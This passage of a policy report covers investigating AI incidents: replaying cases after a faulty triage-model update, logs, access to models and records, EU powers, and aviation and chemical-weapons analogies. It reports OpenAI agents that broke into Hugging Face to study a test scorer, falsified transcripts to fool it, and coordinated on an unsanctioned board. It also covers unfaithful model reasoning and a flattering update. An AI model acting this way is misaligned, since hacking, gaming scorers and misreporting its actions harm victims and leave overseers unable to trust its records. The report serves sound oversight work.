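However, every number in that first test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, showed that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither was testing whether the number was prime. The behaviour had changed, but the test greatly exaggerated the loss of ability. A triage team could make the same mistake by replaying only the cases of patients who came to harm. It also needs to replay cases that went well, including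 ones in which the right answer was that the patient could wait.

An exact rerun may be impossible even if the team has recorded every setting, prompt and tool. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, gave an open-weight model the same prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the computer handled requests in groups, and the size of the group slightly changed the order of its arithmetic. All 1,000 answers were identical when the team at Thinking Machines Lab used software that removed this effect.

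A hospital cannot control how many other customers are using the host's computers, so a rerun may not reproduce the original conditions. One correct rerun is therefore weak evidence that the model was not at fault, and the team cannot estimate how often the model fails from one wrong answer. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, the team needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

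### Deciding whether the AI caused the harm

A useful timeline combines different organisations' records of the developer's release of the update, the host's switch to the new version, the system's recommendation, the nurse's decision and the patient's treatment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that the causal chain can be hard to see when nobody has linked the events. Timestamps need careful matching because the host may log in universal time and the hospitals in local time.

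The timeline may also help test whether an update caused the harm. Suppose the host moved C to the new version on Monday, D on Wednesday and E on Friday. If harmful errors rose in each country on the day it switched, the update is a likely cause. If they rose everywhere on Monday, the team should look for something else that changed that day, such as a new form or an outbreak of disease.

To show that the AI system harmed an individual patient, the team has to establish that its recommendation was wrong, that staff followed it, and that a correct one would have led to a better outcome. If a nurse overrode the recommendation, or no treatment would have prevented the injury, the recommendation did not cause the harm. The team can get most of this evidence only from the hospital's records and staff.

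Investigators can estimate how many errors an update caused without knowing which ones it caused. Suppose the system made 60 harmful errors a day after the update and would have made about 20 under the old version. The update then caused about 40 of the 60, or more if it also corrected some of the old errors. This estimate is enough to justify a repair, but a particular family cannot learn from it whether the update caused the error that harmed their relative.

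Replaying a patient's case many times on the versions from before and after an update can help show whether the update caused a dangerous recommendation. If the old version gave dangerous advice in 1 of 50 runs and the new version in 40 of 50, the update very probably caused the recommendation. If the counts were 25 and 30, the update made little difference. Some cases will remain uncertain, and the people running a compensation scheme would have to decide how to handle them.

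### How many cases to replay

To find out whether the update made the model worse in general, the team gives both versions a sample of past cases and counts the dangerous recommendations. This replay cannot show what happened to the patients. For simplicity, suppose the rates of dangerous recommendations match the rates of harm, 1% before the update and 3% after.

The evaluators' rough figure of 770 cases rests on an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's "power") and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a standard test that compares two separate samples, with n as the number of cases for each version, the calculation is

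n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ (0.03 − 0.01)²

n = 7.85 × 0.039 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The next bracket measures how much the two error rates would vary by chance. The last is the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap would require roughly four times as many cases if the chance variation stayed the same.

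With 765 cases, the team would expect about 8 dangerous recommendations from the old version and 23 from the new one. With 100 cases, it would expect about 1 and 3. But in samples of 100, two versions with the same 1% error rate would differ by two or more errors about a quarter of the time, so a gap of that size would be weak evidence that the new version is worse.

C's hospitals together produce 765 cases in little more than a day, while a single hospital would need eleven or twelve days. The team may need fewer cases if it gives the same ones to both versions. About 390 would be enough if the new version repeated all the old one's errors and added some of its own. There would be no saving if the two versions erred on unrelated cases, and the team won't know which is true until it has compared the results. It would be sensible for the team to plan for 765 cases and stop early only under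 a rule it has agreed on beforehand.

Preferably, the clinicians who score the cases should not know what either version recommended. If they knew which answers came from the suspect update, they might judge those answers more harshly.

The developer may have deleted the old version of the system, perhaps to save storage. How much that harms the investigation depends on what the hospitals kept.

If the team has both the inputs and the old recommendations, it can run the new version on cases from before the update and compare its answers with the stored ones. This measures the overall change nearly as well as running the old version would. However, the team has only one old answer per case and cannot get another, and it cannot see how the old version would have treated a patient who arrived after the update or behaved under different hospital settings.

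If only a report of the old version's 1% error rate survives, the team could test the new version against that figure with about 290 cases. This smaller number is misleading because the calculation treats the 1% as exact. The developer may have measured it on younger patients or used a narrower definition of a dangerous recommendation. Part of the apparent increase would then come from the change in measurement.

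If the team has no usable record of the old version, it must compare what happened to patients before and after the update. The staggered dates in C, D and E would help, but the comparison would still be weaker evidence than a replay. Retraining the old version on the same data would probably produce a slightly different model, and could take far too long.

### Finding the root cause

Once investigators have shown that the update raised the error rate, they still have to explain why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* divides the possible causes into three kinds, all of which can contribute to a single incident. System factors come from how the developer built and trained the model. Contextual factors come from the model's instructions, tools and surroundings. Cognitive errors are failures in carrying out the task itself, such as misunderstanding a request.

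The best way to separate them is to change one thing at a time. Suppose the hospitals in D introduced a new admission form in the same week as the update. The team could run the same cases through each combination of model and form, and might get these invented results:

| | Old form | New form |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% errors | 1% errors |
| New model | 1% errors | 3% errors |

In this example, the added errors appear only when the updated model is used with the new form. The developer and the hospitals could therefore each run an honest test and blame the other, although reversing either change would stop the added errors. Clinicians score the cases once and can use the same answers for all four combinations of model and form, so the extra cost is mostly computing.

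A cause that lies in the model's training is harder for outside investigators to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company concluded that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened another signal that limited flattery. Users could see the flattery but could not have identified the change in training from their conversations. In the triage case, the developer might have rewarded the model for moving patients through more quickly. An outside team could suspect this from the pattern of errors but would need the developer's records to confirm it.

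The AI Investigations playbook advises against starting with the quick option of asking the model what happened, because the answer can contaminate both the record and the responders' memory of events. A model questioned after the incident may just produce a plausible explanation from what the investigator has told it.

Reasoning written at the time is better evidence, but it can be incomplete. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The team can use the same method to check an explanation.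 If the triage model's reasoning cites a patient's blood pressure, the team can change the blood pressure, run the case again and see whether the answer changes.

### Testing the repair

The team should test any repair on cases that the developer did not use in making it, because the new model might do well on the known failures and still do badly on similar patients. The team should also test it with each hospital's real settings, or it could miss a fault like the one in D.

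Showing that a repair is safe takes more cases than showing that the update was dangerous. Suppose the repaired model's true error rate is 1%, the same as the old version's, and the ministry wants evidence that it is less than one percentage point worse. With 80% power and a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model that is a full point worse, the team would need about 1,225 fresh cases for each version. At three minutes a case, four nurses would need about 15 hours to score one set. The ministry could accept a larger difference during an epidemic, but it should set the limit before seeing the results.

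Hospitals and other essential services also cannot stop work to run tests. *SoK* contrasts the controlled, offline tests common in AI security research with the short testing periods available to infrastructure operators, who must keep their services running. One compromise is to have the repaired model make recommendations that staff do not see while they continue to sort patients by hand. Each evening, the team can compare the model's recommendations with the staff's decisions without having exposed anyone to the model's errors.

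### How outside investigators studied OpenAI's agents

The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face intrusion is a rare public example of outsiders using a developer's own records to study an AI incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work of two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher during six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to an unsanctioned message board.

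About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the hacking exercises were accidentally impossible, and agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI's first public explanation, that the agents were looking for answers to their test, was therefore close but incomplete. A fix that only protected the answers better would leave agents with the same impossible tasks and the same reason to study the scorer. The agents' written reasoning also showed that many of them expected the scorer to check how they had reached their solutions, which the investigators understand it did not do. Hugging Face's logs could show that someone had broken in, but they could hardly have revealed this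 mistaken expectation.

The three investigators could not read everything. The 1,300 transcripts were extremely long, and even at an hour each, reading them would have taken one person more than seven months of full-time work. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. A health ministry would struggle to find that much money at short notice, but triage records would be much shorter, and the most important measurement would be a simple count of errors.

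An AI reviewer's flags are less reliable when the problem it is looking for is rare. Suppose it searches 1,300 transcripts, of which 91 (7%) contain the problem. If it finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 73 transcripts correctly and 60 incorrectly, so nearly half of its flags will be wrong. Investigators can correct for this if people read a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the reviewer did not flag.

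About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated misrepresented the agent's actions in places. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and in the cases they examined, the agents' reasoning indicated that the aim was to mislead the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, investigators should not rely on a transcript alone to establish what an agent did. They should compare it with records that the agent could not access, such as those of the host or the organisation affected by the agent's actions.

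The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, many of the times were reconstructed, and the investigators could not explain why a large number of agents stopped early on 12 July. The analysis included only agents that had used the message board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, so it offers little information about why others did not join. OpenAI supplied the records, and provided a fuller set for the third visit after the investigators pointed out that the earlier ones were incomplete.

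The investigators corrected an early mistake by returning with questions. At first they thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a joint project. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the work. If they had gone home after the two days originally planned, they might have published a mistaken account of who was coordinating the other agents.

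The findings rest mainly on these messages and transcripts, not on controlled reruns of the research prototype that did most of the hacking. The records are good evidence of what happened and of the reasons that agents wrote down, but weaker evidence of which part of the prototype's training made it so persistent, or whether it would have behaved differently with solvable tasks. Answering those questions would require rerunning the prototype under different conditions in a secure setting. The investigators did not check OpenAI's separate report, which they had not seen before it came out.

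### What the US agencies recommend

In October 2026, the American standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices, the fifth of which is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. Several others affect whether that evidence will be any good:

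- Companies should monitor agents for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- They should use computing environments only once where possible and restrict communication between agents, which would also make it easier to work out which agent did what.
- They should define how to recognise and grade an incident or near miss, and practise their response.
- They should have a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information.
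- They should work with independent auditors and evaluators, and coordinate with affected parties.

The guidance is voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the US government's most detailed cybersecurity advice on the closed environments in which companies test models. NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices, but they are only partly relevant to a user such as a hospital, because they were written mainly for companies that train and test agents.

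The central definition would also exclude the triage update. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits, but the triage model does what the hospitals asked, though badly. Even when the system is an agent, responders may need to find out why it acted before they can tell whether the definition applies, because the guidance treats actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed. They should preserve the evidence whether or not the definition applies.

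Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's advice leaves victims dangerously exposed. The sections on coordination and outside reports do acknowledge victims, but the practice is voluntary, so it gives an affected state no right to any transcripts.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as areas for further work. It also proposes updating NIST's general guidelines on computer incidents. Many organisations already follow these guidelines, so an update might reach hospitals sooner than a document about test agents.

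### Tamper-evident logs and automated analysis

Better logs would make some of these problems easier to solve. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a free tool that records what an AI agent does. The company supplying the agent runs the log but cannot edit it unnoticed, and the customer can check it. Each entry includes a code calculated from the previous entry (a hash chain), so if someone changes an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next.

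A company that controls all the entries and codes could defeat this method by rewriting an entry and recalculating every later code. The customer therefore needs to keep a recent code where the company cannot alter it. For example, each hospital could send its latest code to the health ministry every night. The ministry would receive no patient data, but it could detect any later change to entries already recorded by then.

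Such logs prove that a record has not changed, but not that it was true or complete to begin with. If the harness misses an action or records a false description of one, the chain will preserve the error. Hash chains alone would therefore not have solved the problem of the falsified transcripts at OpenAI. The log has to take its information from a place the agent cannot influence.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991, and web browsers rely on related public logs to detect fraudulent security certificates. This experience with the underlying cryptography supports the claim that customers can detect changes. It provides much less evidence about whether an agent's log will contain what an investigator needs. A team could test that by hiding a fault in a system and asking outsiders to find it using only the log.

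*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Shaokun Zhang, Ming Yin and colleagues, tested whether language models could find the cause of a failure from the logs of 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. People first identified the agent responsible and the step at which the decisive error occurred, and the models then tried to do the same. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step was right 14.2% of the time.

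Those results date from early 2025, so current models would probably do considerably better. But the experiment used failures whose causes people could label from the log, and in the triage update case the log might not contain the cause. An automated reviewer can reduce how much the team has to read, but the team would still have to test the reviewer's explanation by replaying the case with the supposed cause removed.

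## Who would hold access to the model and its records

Running 765 old cases through two versions of the triage model takes little computing, but someone has to give the investigators access to both. The health ministry in country C controls neither version, and the reasons for the update may exist only in the developer's internal messages. How much of this material outsiders need to see depends on what they are trying to find out.

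### What each kind of access can answer

| Access | Questions it can answer | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, with inputs and outputs | What did the system receive, and what did it recommend or do? | Exposure of patients' records or of weaknesses in a hospital's network |
| Written reasoning, where the developer keeps it | What reasons did the system write down at the time? | Loss of trade secrets, because a rival could train its own model on the reasoning |
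| Queries to the old and new versions | How often does the fault occur, and does the repair work? | Misuse, if the developer has switched off the usual safeguards for the tests |
| Weights | What inside the model produces the fault? | Theft, which nobody can reverse, and breach of export controls |
| Training data and training records | Did the developer's training encourage the fault? | Loss of trade secrets and exposure of personal data |
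| Staff interviews and internal messages | Who knew about the problem, and what do confusing records mean? | Loss of legal privilege, and lawsuits against the staff |

C's team could do most of its work with the hospitals' records and permission to query both versions of the model. It would need the training records to find out why the update made the model worse, but it would rarely need the weights. Even if the team suspected tampering, the host could hash the weights it was running and the developer could compare the result with the hash of the version it had released. Neither would have to hand over the weights.

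Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers. In some countries, a company may lose that protection if it shows the communications to outsiders. A developer that expects lawsuits will therefore probably withhold an internal review that its lawyers commissioned, even if the review identifies the cause of the harm. The privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, so the team should ask for the test results the review relied on.

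Export controls could delay help even from a willing developer. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced closed weights, then announced in May that it would withdraw it before companies had to comply, but it could issue another. American law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so flying an engineer from C to the developer's office might still require a licence. A home state that wanted to help could approve the members of a response team in advance.

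### Five possible holders

In the simplest arrangement, the developer keeps the model and its records, and investigators work at its offices. The weights don't have to be moved, and the engineers who made the update can explain it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the developer's case for this. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company shows it to outside evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. The weakness is that the company under investigation decides what the investigators see, unless a contract or law requires otherwise.

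A home state's AI safety institute would depend less on the developer. The American and British institutes already test advanced models before release, and their staff know how such tests can mislead. But they cannot compel a company to cooperate, and each answers to a government that may want to protect a valuable industry. If A's institute concluded that the hospitals' settings had caused the errors, C would struggle to check that conclusion.

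A regulator with legal powers can demand access to a model and records that the developer would prefer to withhold, and fine it for refusing. This matters most when the developer expects the findings to be embarrassing. However, a regulator's powers usually apply only within its own market. A developer facing a fine is also likely to have its lawyers answer the questions, which takes time while patients are still being harmed.

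A neutral facility could hold a sealed copy of each version that hospitals use. Businesses already have similar arrangements for ordinary software, in which an escrow agent keeps the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt. Both the old version of the triage model and the faulty one would then survive even if the developer lost or overwrote its own copies. The agent could encrypt the weights and divide the key among the developer, the government of A and itself, so that any two could unlock the copy. The developer could not then block an investigation alone, and a thief who broke in would get only an encrypted file.

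The strongest objection to escrow is that every extra copy is another target for thieves. If each site had a 1% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, twenty independent sites would have about an 18% chance of at least one theft. That favours one well-guarded facility over a copy in every affected state, but a facility holding models from several developers would attract the best-equipped thieves. It would also need the right software and computers to run each model. No such facility for AI incidents appears to exist yet, and even if one did, C could not use the copy if the developer and A's government both refused to unlock it.

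Anyone can hold an open-weight model. C could run the suspect version on its own computers without asking permission, and a university in another country could repeat the tests. But the weights do not include the training data, the developer's internal messages or the hospitals' settings, so the team might reproduce the fault without learning why it exists. Criminals can also study the weights to find failures to exploit.

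For most incidents, a combination of holders would work better than any single one. The developer could keep the weights, with a legal duty to preserve each version for a fixed period, and let C's investigators query the model. A regulator would step in if the developer refused. Escrow would be worthwhile only for models whose loss could endanger many people.

### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

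The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows what a developer may offer when no law specifies what it must provide. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let the team from METR and Redwood examine seven questions about activity between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also added one of the questions itself, whether the design of the hacking test had contributed.

The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. The team also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its internal investigation. The dates set by the agreement left out unauthorised message boards that agents had used since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own network.

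METR had already published its view of what a full investigation requires, and The Decoder summarises it in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The comparison below sets those requirements beside the access Wijk and colleagues describe.

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% of the agents, but not of the prototype that ran the other 95% |
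| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 80 transcripts at first, about 285 by the second visit, and a nearly complete set on the third |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| For a deeper study, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes (ablation) | Outside the agreed questions |

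OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the most informative experiments. An incident agreement should allow a controlled restart in a sealed environment.

To check whether it had been given enough transcripts, the team took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board during the second visit and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, it could trace only three to the transcripts it had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. After OpenAI supplied a larger set of transcripts, the team found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely author of another six.

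A triage team could likewise draw 100 recommendations at random from the hospitals' own records and look for each in the logs that the developer supplied. If all 100 were there, the team could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the recommendations were missing from the logs. The test requires a second set of records that the developer did not select. In OpenAI's case, the company supplied both sets, although Hugging Face's logs offered a partial check.

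OpenAI also had considerable influence over the published account. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It let the team publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. Its comments led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues state at the top of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

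Readers criticised these terms in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One said the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that the investigators had used one of the models involved to analyse the evidence. Another argued that no other industry would call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators next time. A third replied that OpenAI had twice let the team return when the first data proved inadequate.

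METR defends the arrangement partly as an excellent precedent for future incidents, because OpenAI brought outsiders into a live investigation and answered their requests for more data. The team took no payment beyond the computing credits, and it stands by its conclusions. But it admits it was aware that it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgment calls while drafting and redacting.

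The criticism of scope is stronger than the criticism of the editing. Nobody outside can tell how much the drafting compromises mattered, and the team did publish findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI. But the scope excluded the questions a future victim would most want answered, such as whether the developer had fixed the cause. The defence also has some force, because without the invitation there would have been only OpenAI's account and whatever Hugging Face could work out from its own logs. The outsiders' report was also longer, at 91 pages to OpenAI's 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

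American officials could not easily fill the gaps. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and called for a federal body able to compel documents and testimony. Two senators requested information by letter, but such letters do not by themselves compel answers. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions as part of a planned Senate inquiry, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms*.

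Anthropic has since offered better terms for a different task, the continuing assessment of its models and safety practices. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could still veto an outside review of an August 2026 risk report, although it made no redactions. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot block what they publish and may redact only narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

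The first results suggest that reviewers with such access can still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. However, Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily, and it gives no rights to a country harmed by the company's models.

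In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that even generous private access has a limit. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the evidence itself should be public because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without an agreed standard, an auditor can offer only a judgment. This is less of a problem for the triage update because clinicians can count dangerous recommendations by a method that outsiders understand, so the developer could keep more of its records confidential without making the result hard to trust.

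### What the European Union can demand

The EU has the clearest legal power to examine general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks" at EU level, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert.

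For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that other software uses to query a model, or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission must give reasons for its request and set a deadline, and the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. Article 92 does not name model weights. The phrase about technical means is probably broad enough to include them, but a developer could dispute whether a particular investigation needs them.

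Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Shortly before they took effect, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Brussels had said nothing in public. It argued that a company's report on itself is not verification, and pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe and therefore subject to the Act. There appears to be no public record that the AI Office had used Article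 92 or 93, in this case or any other, by early December.

The office might have had trouble getting access to the main model anyway. The Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research and generally does not cover testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that one or both exemptions covered its unreleased prototype. If that argument succeeded, Europe's strongest power would have applied only to the model behind about 5% of the agents.

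Articles 92 and 93 would not apply to the triage model because it does only one job, though they might apply to a general-purpose model on which the developer had built it. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems let national authorities demand documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code. If C were in the EU, its own authority would lead, and the AI Office would have a smaller role.

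A state outside the EU has no right to ask for an Article 92 evaluation. It could send its evidence to the AI Office and hope the Office sees the same danger to Europeans, but a fault that harmed patients only in D might not count as a risk at EU level. The Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. A government should therefore negotiate one before an incident, although the EU could still decline to share.

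A small country may get more access through purchasing contracts than through foreign law. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance already require banks to secure rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. C's ministry could likewise refuse to buy a triage model unless the supplier agreed to keep the previous version for 90 days and let approved investigators query both versions. As a small buyer, C might have to join with D and E to get those terms, and the contract would bind the host only if the developer passed the obligations on to it.

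### Air accidents and the choice of laboratory

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict of interest for decades. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it, though that country can delegate some or all of the work. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured can each appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or manufacturer. These representatives can examine the wreckage, see the relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A country whose citizens died can also send an expert, who has fewer rights. The investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame.

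These rules applied when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 157 people on board died. Ethiopia led the investigation, and the United States took part because the aircraft was designed and built there. But Ethiopia lacked the equipment to read the damaged flight recorders, and Germany's investigation bureau declined the job because it did not have the right software.

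Ethiopia then sent the recorders to France's bureau, the BEA, rather than to the American one. The choice reassured people who doubted the impartiality of the United States, whose aviation regulator had certified the aircraft and kept it flying until 13 March, after most other countries had grounded it. The recorders reached Paris on 14 March, and within three days the BEA had extracted the data and given it to the Ethiopian investigators without interpreting it. Ethiopia's transport minister announced clear similarities with the crash of another 737 MAX in Indonesia less than five months earlier. In both accidents, software that relied on a single faulty sensor reading had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

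The neutral laboratory established what was on the recorders, but investigators still disagreed about how to interpret some of it. In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia blamed the bad sensor reading on an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's production. The American investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor, and said the report did not cover the crew's performance enough. They and the BEA each published their own comments, so readers could see both the conclusion of the state leading the investigation and the objections to it. An AI agreement should keep this right to publish a dissent.

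For the triage update, C could lead, with A as the country of design and B as the host's country. C could ask a laboratory in a fourth country to run both versions on the chosen cases while the developer's engineers watched and answered questions. The laboratory would return the counts, and C's team would interpret them.

Two differences make this harder for AI. Ethiopia had the recorders and could choose where to send them, but most of the evidence about the triage model is in A and B. If a hospital saves its own inputs and the model's recommendations, C has something closer to a flight recorder. A crash also has one site, whereas the update harmed patients in three countries. If C, D and E each led a separate investigation, the developer would face three sets of demands for the same records. The three countries could agree that the first to confirm harm will lead the work on the model,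 while each investigates what happened in its own hospitals.

Annex 13 also works because governments already license aircraft, airlines and manufacturers. The government of A may have no comparable authority over its AI developer. Appointing a representative would do little to help C if the representative could not obtain the training records.

### Sending the same evidence to several laboratories

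After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury on 4 March 2018, Britain identified the substance as a Novichok nerve agent and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain wanted confirmation from a source that other governments would find harder to dismiss, so it asked for technical assistance from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons.

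OPCW specialists arrived on 19 March. They took samples of the victims' blood and from contaminated places, and kept track of who had handled each one. The OPCW then sent portions to designated laboratories in member countries, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that status. On 12 April, 39 days after the attack, the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Its public summary did not name the substance, but member governments could read the full report. The OPCW did not say who had carried out the attack.

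The laboratories also received control samples to check the quality of their work. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of another chemical, BZ, and suggested that the OPCW had concealed this. The OPCW replied that a related chemical had been in a control sample it had prepared. Using controls was good practice, but it allowed a critic to cite a true finding that sounded damaging without its explanation. Publishing the testing procedure before the results would help.

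An AI investigation could use the same method. Suppose two laboratories each receive the 765 triage cases and 50 controls, which are cases where clinicians have already agreed on the right answers. Neither laboratory knows which cases are the controls. If one marks ten controls wrongly and the other marks one, C has reason to distrust the first laboratory's count. The host would let both laboratories connect to each version of the model, so nobody would need to distribute the weights.

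The two counts will seldom match exactly, so the laboratories should agree beforehand how large a difference they will attribute to chance. They would also need permission to receive the patients' details, or C's hospitals would have to remove names and other identifying information first. Removing this information takes time, and removing too much, such as a patient's age, could hide the fault.

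The Salisbury case also shows the limits of asking the accused country to take part. Russia proposed a joint investigation with Britain, and the OPCW's executive council voted it down. In an ordinary AI accident, leaving out the developer would be a mistake because it knows the most about the model. But if investigators suspected that A's government or the developer had caused the harm on purpose, they would need to rely more on outside laboratories and records from the affected hospitals.

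### What the affected state gets for its data

An affected state has records of real failures, which the developer wants because they can help it build a better model. Countries have argued for almost twenty years about a similar exchange in medicine. For decades, laboratories sent influenza samples to the WHO's network without asking for anything specific in return. Around the end of 2006, Indonesia, which had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford.

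Indonesia's complaint was reasonable, but withholding the samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians. Without them, scientists could not properly track whether the virus was becoming easier to catch or whether vaccines under development would still match it.

In 2011 WHO members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine manufacturers that receive the samples sign contracts to provide benefits in return, which may include donating at least 10% of the pandemic vaccine they make or selling some of it at affordable prices. Companies that use the WHO's laboratory network also contribute money each year. The framework covers only influenza, so countries had to negotiate new arrangements for other diseases.

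The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend the idea. Participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. But governments left the detailed rules on sharing samples and benefits to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex. They missed their May 2026 target and are still negotiating. Many developing countries want binding contracts before companies can use the material. Several countries with large drug industries worry that strict conditions would slow research.

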